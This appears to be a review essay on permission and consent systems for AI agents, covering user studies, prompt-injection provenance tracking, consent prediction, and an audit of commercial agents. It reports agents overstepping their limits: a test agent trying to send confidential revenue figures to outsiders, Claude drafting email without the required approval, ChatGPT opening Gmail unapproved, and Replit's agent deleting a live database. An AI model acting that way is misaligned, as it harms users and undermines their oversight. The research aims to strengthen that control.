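In the user study, each participant did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual choices of "allow", "deny" and "always allow". The agent overreached in four of the six tasks. In one, it sent a project update to the right people and then tried to email confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the usual prompts. They were evidently more willing to give it when they could limit what it covered. ConLeash also let 41.9% of tool calls run without a prompt because they fell within a boundary the participant had already approved. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

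The 13.3% is surprisingly low for a group in which 13 people said they used "always allow" to dismiss prompts. They may have been more careful than usual because a researcher was moderating the session by video. The main results cover which options people chose and how they rated them, but not how much of the overreach they refused. The study is therefore good evidence that people like and use narrower choices, but it doesn't show that they make safer decisions with them.

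In three further tasks, participants wrote their own prohibitions for a live agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of these 48 prohibitions. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. This is promising because people could state the exact limit they wanted, whereas participants in Yan's experiment had to choose one rule for a whole category of actions, such as sending information.

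All 16 participants said they would trust ConLeash over automated review if ConLeash prompted them about an action that the reviewer classified as safe. But the question was about a single conflict, and choosing the cautious answer didn't subject them to any extra prompts. They might feel differently after a month of such prompts.

### Naming the resource and tracking the source

A file picker treats the user's choice of a file as permission to access it, but an agent often chooses the file itself, so the user needs another way to specify what the agent may access. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, propose permissions that pair a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for 15 October 2026.

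A permission should specify the action as well as the resource. An agent asked to find time for a meeting might delete existing events to make room. If the user has allowed it only to read the calendar and create events, AC4A blocks the deletion.

Before each call, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. If any remain, it blocks the call. For example, it would refuse a request to read three days of a calendar if the agent had permission for only two. A dashboard lists the permissions in force and lets the user remove them.

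The design requires the makers of each calendar or travel site to describe their resources and say which permissions each call needs. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated it on noughts and crosses and a flight booking, which shows that it can work but not whether people would grant sensible permissions.

Tracking where an agent's information came from can also reduce the number of prompts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats material that an attacker could have written, such as an incoming email, as untrusted. If the agent hasn't read any untrusted material, an attacker can't have influenced its next action, so it doesn't need to ask for approval. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. On a standard set of test tasks, tracking alone cut the approvals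 one agent needed from 48.2 to 32.4 on average, without reducing the number of tasks it completed.

No people took part in these tests, which assumed that a user would approve each request. The method protects against prompt injection but not against the agent's own mistakes. A user who vouches for the email without reading it closely also approves any malicious item hidden in the list.

### Predicting what a user would decide

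Wu and colleagues think install-time permission can be useful when someone first connects an account to an agent, but that neither it nor runtime prompts suit the agent's later requests for data. They therefore tried to predict each user's answers, much as an earlier study had done for phone permissions. They asked 205 American adults to train an imaginary personal assistant by each answering 20 questions about sharing data for tasks such as filing taxes or booking travel. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

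The prediction system combines two methods. One program finds participants who made decisions similar to the person's and predicts what that person would choose. A language model receives the more reliable of these predictions, along with the person's earlier decisions, age, education and attitudes to privacy. It then estimates the person's answer and its own confidence.

| When the system predicts | Requests it decides | Accuracy |
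|---|---:|---:|
| Always, with no earlier decisions from the user | 100% | 66.9% |
| Always, with decisions from 1 to 4 earlier questions | 100% | 77.7% |
| Always, with the full history | 100% | 85.1% |
| Only when confident, with the full history | 25.9% | 94.4% |

People had chosen to share in 69.3% of the test decisions, so a program that always shared would have scored slightly above the first figure, although it would have protected nobody. With the full history, the system did much better than such a program, but it still shared 15.2% of the data that people had said they would never share.

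The 94.4% accuracy applies only to the requests the system would decide, about 26 in every 100. It would get one or two of those wrong and leave the other 74 to the user. That would help, but an agent that asked 74 questions would still be tiring to use.

The test was also easier than real use would be. Wu and colleagues left out answers that applied to only one occasion, which made up more than half of all answers. The system therefore had to predict only the decisions that people were willing to make permanent, which were probably the clearest cases. Accuracy was lower for some sensitive data, falling to 59.1% for payment details, mostly because the system withheld details that people would have shared. Withholding data is usually the safer mistake, though it could stop the agent from completing a purchase.

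### Whether a prediction counts as consent

One objection to this approach is that correctly guessing what someone would agree to isn't the same as having their agreement. A friend may know that you would lend a neighbour your car, but the neighbour still needs to ask you. Someone who never sees a request also can't notice that it is unusual.

The objection is strong, but it can't rule out all delegation, because people can choose to have decisions made for them, and a standing rule also decides cases that the user never sees. Still, turning on a prediction system is a much vaguer kind of consent than setting a rule such as "allow searches in this folder". People can tell what the rule covers by reading it, but they have no such way to learn what a prediction system will share next month.

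A prediction system may also copy people's poor choices. In the study, participants shared unnecessary data about 38% of the time when they recognized it was unnecessary, and about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy against what people chose, not what the task required, so a system with a perfect score would reproduce this oversharing.

Approvals from everyday use could be worse examples to learn from than those in the study. The researchers asked participants about privacy at the start to make them more careful, and warned them that the assistant might request too much. A tired user approving the fiftieth prompt of the day gets no such reminder. A system that copied that user's approvals would also show fewer prompts, giving the user fewer chances to correct it.

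Wu and colleagues present their system as a first exploration. They suggest that it should decide only when its confidence is high, and that users should be able to reverse its decisions and give feedback. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* suggests using such predictions to draft rules for the user to edit. This approach comes much closer to real consent, if people read the drafts.

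### What five commercial agents allowed

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner gave five commercial agents access to a test email account or a folder, then changed or withdrew the permission.

| Agent | Control the user had | Problem the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chat app | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each action | It created an email draft without a prompt under "Needs approval" |
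| Claude Cowork | Approval for access to a folder | The app had no way to withdraw the access from a session |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action | Users couldn't approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required |
| Codex | Approval by the user, or automated review | Automated review applied to every tool in the session or to none |

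"Needs approval" did not guarantee that the app would ask the user first, although an unsent draft does little harm and the user had requested this one. The app's log marked the request as needing no approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. Users couldn't turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool entirely. Michael and Roesner reproduced it at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

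The fault in Cowork is easier to overlook because only reopened sessions kept the old access. The only remedies the researchers found were using the operating system's controls, where available, or removing the app.

These results describe the products as of mid-2026, before Anthropic's October announcement about auto mode, so approvals in the Claude apps may now work differently.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 research proposals for user permissions and looked for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Many had two, but none fully had all three. AC4A was among the closest, but its enforcement relies on functions that outside tool makers provide, and those functions may use a model.

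Researchers had paid less attention than companies to letting users revise or withdraw permissions. Six proposals clearly allowed it, but two of those allowed it only between sessions, which is little help to someone who notices a mistake while an agent is partway through a long task.

### Permissions that widen but rarely shrink

The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security* examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let people set limits on what the agent could reach, and 15 used approval prompts. In many of the products, permissions could easily grow during a session but not shrink. For example, Claude Code kept a record of everything the user had chosen to always allow, and Gemini's command-line agent could request wider access when it reached a limit.

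Permissions tend to grow because people notice a missing permission much sooner than an unnecessary one. An agent stops and asks when it lacks access, but nothing prompts the user to remove access it doesn't need. Someone who lets an agent write to a live database for one repair may forget to revoke that access before giving the agent a routine coding task the following week. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during development work, which the survey attributes to an overly broad sandbox setting.

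Some products let people narrow permissions. The survey's main text names only two, OpenClaw and the administrator settings in Cursor, but its appendix lists several others in which permissions can be either widened or narrowed. The survey also says that people rarely reduce access once they have granted it. That is plausible, but the survey relied on public documents and didn't measure what users did.

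None of the 21 products showed users how far their approvals had widened an agent's access during a session. The survey recommends warning users when repeated approvals have greatly increased that access, and letting them tighten limits while the agent is working. Agents could also remove permissions that haven't been used for a while, as Android does for unused apps. But how soon a permission expires would have to depend on how much harm it could do. Waiting a few weeks may be acceptable for permission to read a project folder, but far too long for permission to delete from a live database.
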